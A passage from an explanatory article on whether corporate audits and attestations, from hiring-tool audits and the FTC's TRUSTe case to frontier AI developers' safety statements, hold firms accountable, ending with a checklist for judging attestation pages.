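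Hiring audits have similarly protected companies from scrutiny. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version apparently left out basic figures such as the number of applicants in each group. Gerchick and colleagues also describe an auditor that said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

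Brundage and colleagues share the worry about paperwork, and warn that audits of frontier developers could turn into "a checkbox exercise". They don't think publishing more documents would solve the problem, because many of the important details are confidential and take expertise to interpret. Instead, they propose giving independent experts access to those details. But outside auditors can be dishonest too. Wright and colleagues cite air pollution research that found regulated firms and third-party auditors had fabricated data.

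Defenders of attestation can point to the same cases. The FTC could accuse TRUSTe of deception because TRUSTe had publicly promised a yearly check. Without that promise, skipping the reviews might have been only poor service. In the settlement announcement, the FTC's chairwoman said the agency would "not hesitate to take action" against companies that break their promises to the public. The comptroller's staff in New York could find 17 potential problems because employers had posted their audits. State attorneys general are now using AI developers' safety statements against the developers in much the same way.

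Expecting to sign or publish something can also change what a company does. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law.

Which side is right depends mostly on how specific the claim is and what happens to a firm that makes a false one.

| Condition | Favours the critics | Favours the defenders |
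|---|---|---|
| Wording | Almost any conduct would satisfy the claim | A particular event would prove the claim false |
| Coverage | The firm decides privately whether the rule applies | Outsiders can check whether it applies |
| Checking | The certifier accepts the firm's answers | The certifier reads records and sometimes refuses a certificate |
| Old statements | The firm overwrites them | A regulator or archive keeps them |
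| Regulators | They treat the attestation as a reason not to inspect | They use it to decide what to inspect |
| Penalties | A false statement costs less than keeping the promise | A false statement costs more |

The defenders' case also depends on enforcement, which can take years. TRUSTe began skipping reviews in 2006, and the FTC announced its settlement in November 2014. Frontier developers now release new models every few months, so a similar delay would span many releases. A record that leads to liability can still deter a developer that expects to be caught, but it does little for people whom a dangerous model harms in the meantime.

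### Checks for any attestation page

A reader can apply these checks without any inside information:

1. Find the verb. "Meets" claims more than "aligned with" or "working towards".
2. Open the criteria and note their version and date. Give no credit for keeping a promise that nobody could break.
3. Look for the models and period covered, and see whether they include models that the developer uses only internally.
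4. Find out who checked the claim, who chose and paid them, and whether they read records or just asked questions.
5. Search for a failure. If an auditor never reports one, a pass from that auditor means little.
6. Compare the page with last year's version. If the old one has disappeared, try a public archive.
7. Look for gaps in the evidence, such as missing data, redactions, or tests that the developer planned but didn't report.
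8. Estimate how likely a developer that broke its rules would be to publish the same page. If the answer is "almost as likely", the page should barely change the reader's mind.
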